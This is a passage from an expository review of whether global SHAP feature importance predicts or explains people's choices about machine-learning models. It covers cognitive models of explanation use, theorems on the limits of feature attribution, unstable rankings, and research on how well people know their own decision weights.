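where U is the probability that the change reverses the network's answer, T is the expected time, and γ is the cost of a second to that person. Each item read adds one second and each mental calculation two. Suppose that inverse calculation succeeds 47% of the time and takes 12 seconds, while repeating an earlier change succeeds 21% of the time and takes 2. (The success rates are close to CoXAM's for wine, and the times are invented.) The two strategies have equal value when γ is 0.026. For anyone who would give up more than 2.6 percentage points of success to save a second, repeating is the better choice.

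CoXAM's controller, a small neural network, learns which strategies have the highest value, starting with practice on four other datasets. In the counterfactual task, its reward depends on whether a change really reverses the explained model's answer, and its inputs include each strategy's past success rate. Participants received no feedback on their changes, so they could only guess at these rates. CoXAM may therefore choose strategies better than a person in the same position could.

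### How well CoXAM predicts the choices

CoXAM predicted people's choices better than global SHAP importance did in all six groups. The last column shows how much lower its NLL was.

| Data | Explanation | NLL of CoXAM | Average probability given to the chosen feature | Improvement over global SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Rules | 35.6 | 0.41 | 6.5 |
| Wine | Weights | 51.8 | 0.27 | 4.5 |
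| Wine | Mix | 45.0 | 0.32 | 9.7 |
| Mushrooms | Rules | 45.8 | 0.32 | 4.4 |
| Mushrooms | Weights | 50.6 | 0.28 | 4.5 |
| Mushrooms | Mix | 46.6 | 0.31 | 4.4 |

The improvement is consistent but modest. Global SHAP importance, with nothing fitted to the participants, achieved between 64% and 83% of CoXAM's improvement over the random baseline. People with weights were the hardest to predict for both methods. CoXAM gave the feature they chose an average probability of only 0.27 or 0.28, so even if the strategy account is right, it leaves much of their behavior unexplained.

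The improvement was largest for people who saw a mix of weights and rules on wine. Switching between strategies is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although one fixed set of probabilities might do badly for people who could switch. CoXAM's fitted version of these participants mostly crossed thresholds, and the same mix on mushrooms brought no extra improvement.

Rawshan and colleagues used CoXAM to estimate that people who saw rules repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials. In the simulations, repeating reversed the network's answer in only 21% to 25% of wine trials and 31% to 33% of mushroom trials. The two strategies based on weights succeeded about half the time on wine and slightly less often on mushrooms.

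Frequent repetition would help explain why SHAP's predictions were most accurate for the group that saw rules on wine, even though that group seldom reversed the network's answer. People who keep changing the same high-ranking feature are easy to predict but rarely reverse the answer.

However, people could follow the tree correctly and still fail. With the tree on the screen, simulated threshold crossing reversed the tree's answer for 61.3% of wines but the network's answer for only 33.2%, so the tree was a poor guide to the network's answer after a change.

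The correlation between CoXAM's simulated accuracy and human accuracy was also lower on this task (0.72) than on forward simulation (0.91). Both correlations are across the combinations of dataset, explanation and whether the explanation was on the screen.

### Strategies for predicting the output

CoAX, the companion study by Rawshan and colleagues, applies the same approach to forward simulation. Its 335 online participants used five features to predict a model's output for wines, areas of forest or people's incomes. One group saw no explanation. Another saw unsigned importance scores for each case, which the researchers made by setting to zero any score that counted against the model's answer. A third saw signed attributions, with bars pointing toward one answer or the other. The scores came from SHAP for the forest data and from LIME for the other two datasets. These were local scores,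 so the study does not directly test global SHAP importance.

Each participant completed two sessions. Each session began with ten practice cases with feedback, followed by 36 test predictions without feedback. Participants in the explanation groups saw the explanation for half of the test predictions.

The think-aloud interviews suggested four strategies. The first is to attend only to features that seem to matter in general, as the students without explanations did. CoAX imitates this by comparing each feature's average value between the two outputs in the remembered cases and keeping the features that differ most, relative to how much their values vary:

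tⱼ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two outputs, s is the feature's standard deviation and N is the number of remembered cases. The model then predicts from cases with similar values on those features, giving more influence to closer and more recent ones:

P(y) = total similarity to remembered cases with output y / total similarity to all remembered cases

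In the second strategy, people look at the features with the highest scores for the case in front of them and recall cases with similar values. In the third, they work out which way each feature pushes the prediction and add up the scores. In the fourth, they look only for patterns in the scores. For example, one student thought that a wine was Type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, regardless of the values of those two features.

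Rawshan and colleagues fitted the strategies to each participant's test answers and kept the one with the lowest BIC. The following shares exclude the 14.2% of participants best described as answering at random, and the ranges cover the three datasets.

| Explanation | Fixed set of features | Features with the highest scores | Adding up scores | Pattern of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | – | – | – |
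| Unsigned scores on screen | 22–35% | 18–37% | 37–39% | 3–7% |
| Signed attributions on screen | – | – | All | – |
| Signed attributions in practice, hidden at test | The rest | – | 32–65% | – |

People's strategies depended heavily on the display. People with signed attributions all added them up, while people with unsigned scores split among four strategies, and a fifth to a third of them reasoned as if the scores weren't there. When the signed attributions disappeared, many people went back to a fixed set of features. Adding up was also the most accurate strategy for people with unsigned scores, and ignoring the scores was the least accurate.

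People who saw signed attributions may not have learned which features mattered. On the forest data, they predicted 94.7% of outputs correctly with the attributions on screen and 56.6% without them. People who had never seen an explanation got 58.0% right. Because local SHAP values can be added together, people can usually work out the model's output from them without remembering anything about the features.

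Global SHAP importance is most likely to predict people's decisions under the strategy inferred for those without explanations, because the features whose values differ most between the two outputs will often be the ones that affect the model's output most. But a feature can also differ between the outputs only because it is correlated with another feature that the model uses. With ten practice cases, people may also settle on the wrong features by chance.

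### Whether the strategies are real

The CoAX results support this account less than the strategies' plausibility suggests. Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three ordinary machine-learning methods: a decision tree, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbor method, which copies the answers from the most similar practice cases. These methods learned from the same ten practice cases, and the researchers tuned them to each participant's answers. The table compares CoAX with the best of the three. Its NLL values are averages per prediction, and random guessing would score 0.69.

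| Explanation | NLL of best simple method | NLL of CoAX | BIC of best simple method | BIC of CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.47 | 26.7 | 26.0 |
| Unsigned scores | 0.59 | 0.38 | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| Signed attributions | 0.43 | 0.31 | 21.3 | 25.7 |

CoAX has the best NLL in every group, but its lead in the first two nearly disappears under BIC, which penalizes its extra parameters. For signed attributions, its BIC is worse than that of both the neural network (21.3) and the nearest-neighbor method (22.3), although the published table marks CoAX as the best fit. This is the group in which every participant who wasn't answering at random supposedly used the same strategy.

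The BIC penalty for adding up scores does not match the number of parameters listed in the study's appendix. For 18 predictions with an average NLL of 0.31, the BIC is 2 × 18 × 0.31 = 11.2 plus ln 18 = 2.89 per fitted parameter. A score of 25.7 implies five parameters, but the appendix lists only three. With three, the BIC would be about 19.8, and CoAX would have the better score for signed attributions. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

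Even if a program clearly predicted people's answers best, that would not show that people carry out its steps. Dawes calls a model "paramorphic" if it reproduces a judge's answers without describing how the judge reached them. For example, a weighted sum can imitate an expert who never calculates one. In this study, the researchers did not ask the online participants how they reached each answer. They inferred a strategy from 18 yes-or-no answers at a time, and if two strategies agree on 15 of them, only the other three can distinguish the strategies.

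The classification of 14.2% of participants as random is uncertain for the same reason. Some may have been guessing, but others may have followed a procedure that none of the students mentioned in the interviews. If someone consistently applied a mistaken rule, their answers could fit all the programmed strategies badly and so appear random.

CoXAM's estimate that 43% of rules trials repeated an earlier change is also inferred from fitted strategies. Someone who lowers the alcohol content of every wine might be repeating themselves, crossing the threshold at the top of the tree, or acting on a belief that alcohol matters most. The size of the change can help distinguish these explanations, and Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to the sizes as well as to the choice of feature. A person who crosses a threshold will stop just below 11% whatever the wine's starting value, while a person who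 copies an earlier change may lower the alcohol by the same amount each time. But neither pattern shows why the person first chose alcohol, which may have been because they noticed that it affected the network's answers.

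## The case that a SHAP ranking answers a different question

Global SHAP importance averages a feature's effect over many cases, so someone may know that a feature affects a model's answers in general and still not know how to reverse one particular answer. The best feature to change for that case can be one with a low global SHAP ranking, and a person who picks it may be reasoning better than one who follows the ranking.

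In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raised an early version of this objection. They argued that the game-theory problem behind the Shapley value does not match its proposed uses in explaining models, except in narrow settings where the values have a clear meaning.

### The refused applicant

For the first lender's applicant with sufficient income and a past default, only removing the default leads to approval. The global SHAP forecast gives that choice a probability of 0.17, compared with 0.5 for the random baseline. The applicant's local SHAP values identify the right change, because only the default has a negative value.

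On applications like these, the forecast fits someone who has learned nothing about the lender better than someone who understands it perfectly. The expert removes the default every time, and over ten such applications the forecast's NLL for those choices is 17.9, worse than the random baseline's 6.9. For someone who raises the income every time, and so never gets anyone approved, the NLL is only 1.8.

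The result depends on the mix of cases. Of every 50 refused applicants whom a single change could help, 45 need only a higher income and five need only the default removed from their record. The expert makes the right change for all 50, and the global SHAP forecast scores 17.2, about half the random baseline's 34.7 (lower is better). For an expert, the forecast beats chance as long as fewer than about 32% of the cases require removing the default.

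The objection is compatible with the direct test, in which global SHAP importance beat chance in all six groups. If one feature is the best thing to change for most wines, people who judge each wine separately will still choose it often. The objection is to treating the ranking as the correct answer. When a participant's choice departs from the ranking, the researcher has to check whether the chosen feature could have reversed the output before calling the choice a mistake.

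### Contributions and the effects of a change

Local SHAP values are also easy to misread as predictions about what a change would do. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a doctor who uses a model that predicts heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old, so the doctor concludes that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at an older age. But the paper also shows a patient whose predicted risk went down when only their age was raised, even though the SHAP value of age went up with age among similar patients.

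This can happen because changing one feature may also change the SHAP values of the others. In the lender example, an applicant who fails both conditions has local SHAP values of −0.225 for income and −0.225 for credit record. If the applicant removes the default, the credit record value rises by 0.25 to +0.025, which looks like progress. But the income value falls by 0.25 to −0.475, so the total is unchanged and the lender still refuses the loan.

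The problem disappears if the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. The second lender's model is additive because it adds 0.9 points for income to 0.5 for a clean record. Removing a default there raises the local value of the credit record from −0.45 to +0.05, and the score rises by the same 0.5. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for small regions of similar cases. If each feature's SHAP value hardly depends on the other features in such a region, an additive model closely matches the original there.

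Even then, the applicant wants a loan, not a higher score. Suppose the second lender approves scores of at least 0.8. An applicant who meets neither condition can get approval by raising the income, but not by removing the default. With a cutoff of 1, the same applicant needs both changes. The score's global importances don't depend on the cutoff, so they are 0.45 and 0.09 in both cases.

### From predictions to decisions

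Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, made this distinction between a prediction and a decision the center of their case against importance scores. They considered a system with three yes-or-no features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, that acts whenever its score is at least 1. In their first example the score is

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

For a case with all three features present, the score is 22, and SHAP assigns 6 points each to A₁ and A₂ and 10 to A₃. Yet A₃ never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the score is at least 1 without A₃. If both are absent, the score is 0 with or without A₃.

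Calculating SHAP values for the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0, doesn't solve the problem. It gives A₃ a value of zero and the other two 0.5 each. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found two more scoring rules that produce these same values, but a different set of changes reverses the decision under each rule.

| Score | SHAP values of A₁, A₂, A₃ for the decision | What reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
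| A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing A₁ and A₂ together |
| A₁A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing either A₁ or A₂ |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing any one of the three |

Under the last rule, a feature with a SHAP value of zero can reverse the decision on its own. Its effect is +1 in some orders of arrival and −1 in others, and these effects cancel in the average.

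The lender's rule is A₁A₂, which creates a difficulty for local values in that example too. An approved applicant who lost either the income or the clean record would lose the loan, but the two features' local values, measured against the lender's population, are +0.475 and +0.075. Someone asked to reverse the approval could sensibly change either feature, although one has more than six times the SHAP value of the other.

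To see whether such cases arise with real data, Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a credit system using 71,938 loans from Lending Club, which matches borrowers with investors. They fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, and the system refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 23%. For each of four refused loans, SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature in the decision. They then replaced features with their average values and searched for the smallest sets of replacements that would lead to approval. One of the loans had six such sets and another had fifteen, but the only set they shared was the loan amount alone.

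For the loan with fifteen sets, the researchers also supposed that the applicant could change only the loan amount and the income. Each had a SHAP value of 0.5, and changing either was enough to change the decision. When the researchers made the cutoff 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant had to change both, but the SHAP values did not change. The stricter cutoff had this effect even though the model had no complicated interactions between features.

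However, which features would reverse a decision depends on what counts as a change. When the researchers replaced features with values typical of similar approved applicants instead of overall averages, the loan amount no longer appeared in the explanations, and a higher income was enough to reverse all four loan decisions. In the direct test, participants could move a slider to any value, so several features may have been able to reverse the network's answer for a given wine. A counterfactual standard is closer to the participants' task than a SHAP ranking, but it doesn't always identify a single correct feature.

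### A theorem about guessing from SHAP values

The examples so far show that SHAP values can mislead someone who wants to change an output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this type for methods that, like SHAP, give each feature a score for a single prediction. The result has three main conditions.

The method must be complete, which is another name for the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The method must also be linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the score it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP satisfies both conditions. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the case in question and follow simple straight-line pieces elsewhere.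 Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. (The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously and that some of the background data lie outside the neighborhood of the case.)

Now suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output for one applicant. The user sees only the SHAP values and applies some rule to them, such as "a positive value means that more income helps". Bilodeau and colleagues grade the rule with two numbers. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it answers "helps", taken over all models in which more income helps. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it answers "hurts", taken over all models in which more income hurts. A user who ignores the SHAP values and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both. One who always answers "helps" gets 1 and 0. The two numbers add up to 1 either way, and this is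 what the theorem means by random guessing. It states that for every rule based on the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

The proof is easiest to see with a single feature, such as income. Completeness then means that income's SHAP value equals the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two models both give a score of 0.5 to an applicant who earns $50,000. As income goes from $45,000 to $55,000, the first model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. We can choose each model's scores outside that range so that its average over all applicants is 0.3. Income then has a SHAP value of +0.2 in both models, although earning more helps the applicant under the first and hurts under the second. No rule based only on that value can tell the two models apart. Linearity extends the argument to several features,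 because income has the same SHAP value when a model has other inputs but its output depends only on income.

The same construction works whether a model's output stays the same or changes sharply when income changes slightly. A feature with a SHAP value of zero may therefore not be safe to ignore, and changing a feature with a large value may have no effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to recourse, which means finding changes that would get a person a better outcome from a model. In their easy version of the problem, the user only has to say whether the output is higher on average when a feature goes up a little than when it goes down a little. SHAP values cannot guarantee better answers than guessing even on this task, and a real applicant would also have to know which feature to change and by how much.

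Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it leaves the user with a less complex set of models to consider than the prediction alone does. By this definition, SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general.

### What can happen and what usually happens

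A defender of SHAP can reply that the theorem's specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over all models in the class, so a single contrived model can make a rule look bad even if it works for nearly every model anyone would train. The theorem also does not apply to classes that are too simple, such as linear models, for which SHAP and most similar methods correctly recover the effects of changes.

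Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated the reply and examined how SHAP performs on average. They took a family of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, and drew *a* from a normal distribution. Under mild assumptions about the background data, the SHAP value at x = 1 had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether the output rose or fell. In almost all the experiments, SHAP values predicted this about as well as guessing. On the tabular datasets, simpler methods that measure the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better. The failure therefore occurred in networks trained in the ordinary way on real data. However, the experiments tested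 only small changes, and a person with a slider can make large ones.

None of this limits how well SHAP can predict people's choices. The theorem is about users drawing conclusions about a model from SHAP values, whereas the direct test used SHAP importance to predict what people would choose. Those predictions can be accurate even if changing the top-ranked feature doesn't change the model's output. The theorem also deals with SHAP values for a single case, whereas global importance averages their absolute values over a dataset.

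Its bearing on people's choices is indirect. If people pick features because of what a change would do, and SHAP values do not reliably reveal this, then nothing guarantees that their choices will agree with SHAP. People can discover the effects of changes in another way, by watching the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same thing to anyone who needs a reliable answer, namely to run the model on many altered cases. For a model whose output never changes faster than its input, they calculate that n random trials detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ with a probability of

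1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

With an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. Searching ten features together takes roughly 20,000 trials. The participants in the direct test saw the network's answers for only 40 items, and nobody had altered those items one feature at a time. They could learn broad patterns, but probably not the exact effect of changing each feature.

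### How stable the ranking is

Treating the SHAP ranking as the standard for good choices also assumes that a model has one stable ranking, which may not hold when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a lender that retrains its model on the same data with a different random seed. Income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so one version of the model may rely more on income and the next more on the ratio. If so, a single ranking that places one feature above the other must be wrong for one of the versions.

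Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, which is a different condition from the one of the same name in the theorem about guessing. The order of two interchangeable features in a single model's ranking is random, so two training runs disagree half the time. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the importances over at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1%, but it meant reporting ties between features that the data cannot separate.

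The size of the distortion depends on the model. A boosted-tree model builds many small trees in sequence, and when two features are correlated, the one that happens to come first absorbs the information they share. The simplest theory predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, this feature will look 5.3 times as important as the other. In simulations that counted how often trees of different depths used each feature, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5.

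SHAP values can also depend on how analysts prepare the data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature by local SHAP value. The researchers sorted ages into 12 equal ranges, replaced each age with the median of its range, and recalculated the SHAP values. Age dropped to fifth place, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.37, although the classifier was the same.

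In other experiments, sorting ages into ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in some people's SHAP rankings. The researchers retrained the classifier on the altered data, so part of the shift may reflect a real change in the model. Local ranks can also move more than ranks based on a global average. Even so, a person choosing what to change in an application cannot know how an analyst grouped the ages.

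Feature rankings can also differ between models trained on the same data. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) trained six models to predict whether medical shipments traveled by air or by surface transport. Their average accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%. For each pair of models, the study divided the number of features in both top-five lists by the number in either list. The result averaged 0.44, or about three shared features out of five, and ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1.00 (all five).

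Retraining the same type of model gave an overlap of 0.80 for boosted trees but only 0.38 for a small neural network. The direct test used neural networks, so a retrained network might have led to a different forecast.

The freight models' SHAP rankings differed because the models relied on different features, and each ranking fitted its own model. When Balfaqih and Arief replaced a model's five highest-ranked features with average values, its predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. Someone with shipping experience might therefore agree with one model's ranking and disagree with another's without having changed their mind.

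Finally, the ranking depends on how one summarizes the local values. In the income model that Okeson and colleagues examined, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP value but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest local values. A few people with very large losses accounted for the difference. When seven developers saw rankings by four summaries, they became less certain about what the model had learned, and one said, "I'm not sure which one to trust".

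For the lender, the local values of income run from −0.475 to +0.475, a range of 0.95, and those of the credit record run from −0.675 to +0.075, a range of 0.75. Shares based on range would assign removing the default a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.17. The prediction would be much better for the refused applicant with a default, but worse overall. For the expert who handles all 50 applicants correctly, the NLL would rise from 17.2 with the usual shares to 30.3.

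### Whether the forecast survives

Local SHAP values avoid much of the trouble with the refused applicant. A forecast that divided the probability among only the features that count against the application would give the right change a probability of 1 for every refused applicant whom a single change could help. This suggests that the lender's problem comes mostly from averaging over cases, and less from Shapley's formula.

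That success depends on the lender's rule being simple, though. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that, for some classifiers, Shapley values give more importance to features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to provably relevant ones. Local values are safer when they come with evidence that they hold for similar cases. Günther and colleagues propose showing a doctor the values for the 50 most similar patients, along with bounds on how much the prediction could change if a patient were older or younger. Where the bounds are wide, the doctor can see that the SHAP values do not reveal the effect of age.

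Instability is also less damaging to a forecast than it first appears. In the direct test, the SHAP importances came from the same network that participants had learned about, so disagreement with another network would not have affected the result. The risk is greater for a company that retrains its model every month, because its ranking may change while its customers still use what they learned from the previous version.

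How much a changed ranking hurts depends on how far apart the swapped features are. Suppose people pick two of the six features 30% and 25% of the time, and retraining swaps these two shares in the SHAP forecast. Over 40 choices, the expected NLL rises by

40 × (0.30 − 0.25) × ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.4

This is far smaller than SHAP's lead over the random baseline in the direct test, which was at least 15.4 in every group. If the two shares are 40% and 20%, the same calculation gives 5.5. Such a swap would still leave SHAP well ahead of chance, but it would reduce that lead by about as much as the typical gap between SHAP and CoXAM, which was 4.4 to 6.5 in five of the six groups.

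## How to tell which features a person used

The three positions differ partly because they rely on different measures of which features a person used. Supporters of SHAP can cite the features people choose to change, while the strategy account is based on programs fitted to people's answers. Other researchers ask people what mattered to them, or record what people look at and mention. These measures can give different results even for someone who makes no mistakes.

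### One expert, four measures

An expert who understands the first lender's rule perfectly predicts the lender's decision for every applicant. When the lender refuses someone and changing one feature would get them approved, the expert makes that change. The table shows how each measure would divide the expert's use between the two features.

| Measure | Income | Credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Feature the expert changes | 90% | 10% |
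| Feature the expert says mattered | 50% | 50% |
| Feature the expert looks at, reading income first | 67% | 33% |
| Feature the expert looks at, reading the credit record first | 47% | 53% |
| Global SHAP importance in a model of the expert's decisions | 83% | 17% |

Counting which features people change records their behavior directly, but it misses features they checked and left alone. Of every 50 refused applicants who could be approved after one change, 45 need only a higher income, so the expert usually changes income. But to know that a higher income will be enough, the expert must have seen that the credit record was clean. Choices also depend on what people can change. Participants in the direct test had a slider for every feature, whereas a real applicant cannot change their age, however much it matters to the lender.

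If you ask the expert what mattered, they can truthfully answer that both features count equally, because the lender requires both. Asking people can reveal a rule that can't be inferred from any single choice. But people may not know what influenced them, or may describe what they think should have mattered.

Which features an expert looks at depends on the order in which they read them. Suppose two experts both reject any applicant who has a low income or a past default. The one who reads income first can skip the credit record for the half of applicants whose income is too low, while the one who reads the credit record first can skip income only for the one in ten with a default, even though they make the same decisions. Tracking where people look therefore shows what information could have affected a decision, but not how much it counted. What people mention is also incomplete, since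 they may leave out whatever seems too obvious to say.

A model of the expert's decisions shows how those decisions vary with the features, without relying on the expert's memory or honesty. But like any global SHAP ranking, the result depends on the mix of cases.

### SHAP on the AI and SHAP on a model of the person

To get the last row of the table, researchers collect one person's decisions on many cases and train an imitation model to predict them from the features. They then calculate global SHAP importance for the imitation model. The resulting ranking describes the person's decisions rather than the AI's.

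If the ranking from a person's decisions agrees with the AI's ranking, the person and the AI respond to the same features. The person may not be aware of this, and need not have learned it from the AI. To test whether people know which features they used, researchers can compare what people say they used with the ranking from their own decisions. Testing whether people know which features the AI uses requires asking them about the AI, not themselves, and comparing their answers with the AI's ranking.

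Suppose a second person believes the lender looks only at income. This person predicts approval for everyone with sufficient income and is right about 95% of applicants, and wrong only about those who have both sufficient income and a default.

| Person | Correct predictions | What the person says mattered (income / credit record) | SHAP on a model of the person | SHAP on the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
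| Expert | 100% | 50% / 50% | 83% / 17% | 83% / 17% |
| Income only | 95% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 83% / 17% |

The expert's report matches neither SHAP ranking, even though the expert understands the lender perfectly. The other person's report exactly matches the ranking from their own decisions, and it is closer to the lender's ranking than the expert's report is. A researcher who treated agreement with SHAP as a sign of understanding would wrongly conclude that this person understands the lender better than the expert does.

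How reliable a ranking from an imitation model is also depends on how well the model predicts the person's decisions. SHAP can divide up the model's predictions exactly even if those predictions are poor, so researchers should first test the model on decisions they did not use to train it.

### What stockbrokers and doctors knew about their own judgments

Psychologists compared fitted weights with self-reports decades before SHAP. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending buying. Each company had one of two values for each of eleven factors, such as dividend yield and near-term prospects. Afterward, each broker divided 100 points among the factors according to how important they had been.

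How well the brokers' points matched each factor's importance in their own ratings depended on how Slovic calculated importance. One index used the size of each factor's effect on the average rating. Broker A's points were extremely close to this index, while Broker B's were less close. The other index used the share of the variance in the ratings that each factor explained, and both brokers' points were far from it.

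The two indices differ because variance depends on squared effects. Broker A's average rating was 4.53 when near-term prospects were poor and 6.70 when they were good, an effect of 2.17. The trend in the stock's recent low prices had an effect of 0.45. Near-term prospects therefore mattered about five times as much as the price trend by effect size and 22 times as much by variance. In an additive model, global SHAP importance would also give a ratio of about five, because each factor took each of its two values in half the cases and its importance would therefore be half its effect.

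Slovic preferred the index based on effect sizes because he thought experts should have some insight into their own weights. His reasoning is sensible, but it assumes part of what the comparison was meant to test.

Broker A's ratings also show how a fitted model can miss features that a person used. He had chosen the 11 factors himself as the minimum he needed, yet only six had a statistically significant effect on their own. Four of the other five mattered in combination with other factors. Dividend yield, for example, hardly changed his average rating, but he preferred a high yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. He explained that a high dividend compensates for poor earnings, whereas a growing company should be investing its money. A model with one fixed weight per factor would have made it look as if he ignored the yield. SHAP on a model that included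 the combination would have assigned the yield some importance.

Someone who can't state accurate weights might still recognize them. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) tested this with 32 British family doctors, who tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the policies researchers had fitted to their decisions. This suggests that a doctor who fails to recognize a fitted policy may simply find the recognition test hard. It doesn't show that people recognize their policies better than they can state them.

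In a second experiment, 30 doctors selected which information to see before deciding on a prescription. Their selections resembled their ratings of what had influenced them, but not the fitted measure of what they had used. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to and mistaken it for what changed their decisions. If so, agreement between self-reports and records of what people looked at would be weak evidence that either one measures influence.

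### When self-reports do well

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, notes that such tests compare two attempts to recover a person's policy, one from statistics and one from the person's description. Either can be wrong. For example, someone who uses take-the-best has no fixed weights to report, so asking them to divide 100 points among the features makes them misdescribe how they decide.

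Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that research in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated how well people can report the way they choose, because it assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. They had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, with nine attributes per option, and then report their weights and any shortcuts they had used. Only 40% of participants weighed and added all the attributes. When the researchers modeled each person's choices with the method that fit them best, the average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

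About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also knew more about how they chose than observers could infer from their choices. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid more for accurate answers, averaged correlations of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies.

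These are good reasons not to dismiss self-reports, but the researchers had told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and the choices expressed personal preferences. Someone learning how a neural network classifies wine has to discover facts about the network, and knowing what they want in a home may not help them do that.

A self-report can also fail to match a fitted weight because the researcher measured the wrong thing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether people who cared more about a quality of AI responses, such as being factual, also rewarded it more in their ratings. The data came from 1,396 people who said how important seven such qualities were to them and then rated responses on a 100-point scale. When the researchers measured the qualities from the text, for instance by counting numbers and capitalized words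 as a sign of factual content, the average link was 0.08 points, which could easily be due to chance. When they used other participants' opinions of the AI model behind each response, the link was a clear 0.93 points. This problem is smaller for wines described by six labeled numbers, because the person and the fitted model use the same list.

### Moral choices about kidneys

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) compared participants' self-reports with SHAP values from models of those participants' choices. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two hypothetical patients who needed the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, number of dependents and past violent crimes. The researchers trained a separate logistic regression on each participant's choices from each session. They drew the features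 independently for most comparisons, which largely avoids the problem of dividing credit between correlated features.

The 132 people who completed all five sessions then used a seven-point scale to score how strongly each feature had counted for or against a patient in their decisions, and ranked the features by influence. They could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers converted the scores into shares, ignoring their signs, and measured how far these were from the SHAP shares. They did the same for the features that people mentioned in their descriptions, and compared people's rankings with SHAP's.

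The gap measured by scores was larger for people who answered more consistently when the same comparison was repeated, though the difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people relied on very few features but still scored several others as relevant. The groups did not differ significantly when the gap was measured by ranks (p = 0.65) or by descriptions (p = 0.25).

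The scoring scale may account for some of the gap. Suppose SHAP gives a participant's top three features 80%, 15% and 5%, and the participant scores them 3, 2 and 1. Those scores convert to 50%, 33% and 17%, so the top feature is off by 30 percentage points even though the rankings match. On a scale from −3 to 3, the participant can't report that the first feature counted 16 times as much as the third, short of scoring the third zero. People who rely heavily on one feature will therefore look the least accurate.

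The significance tests compare groups of participants, so they don't establish how well people knew their own weights overall. The gaps could be similar in every group whether they were all small or all large. The participants who reported on themselves were also unusually persistent, since only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks finished all five sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Neural networks trained on individual participants' choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. If a person's priorities shifted between sessions, a single report at the end may be accurate about the last session but wrong about the first.

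The participants made their choices without AI, so the study is evidence about whether people know their own priorities but cannot show whether they would follow an AI's ranking.

### What people mention when an AI helps

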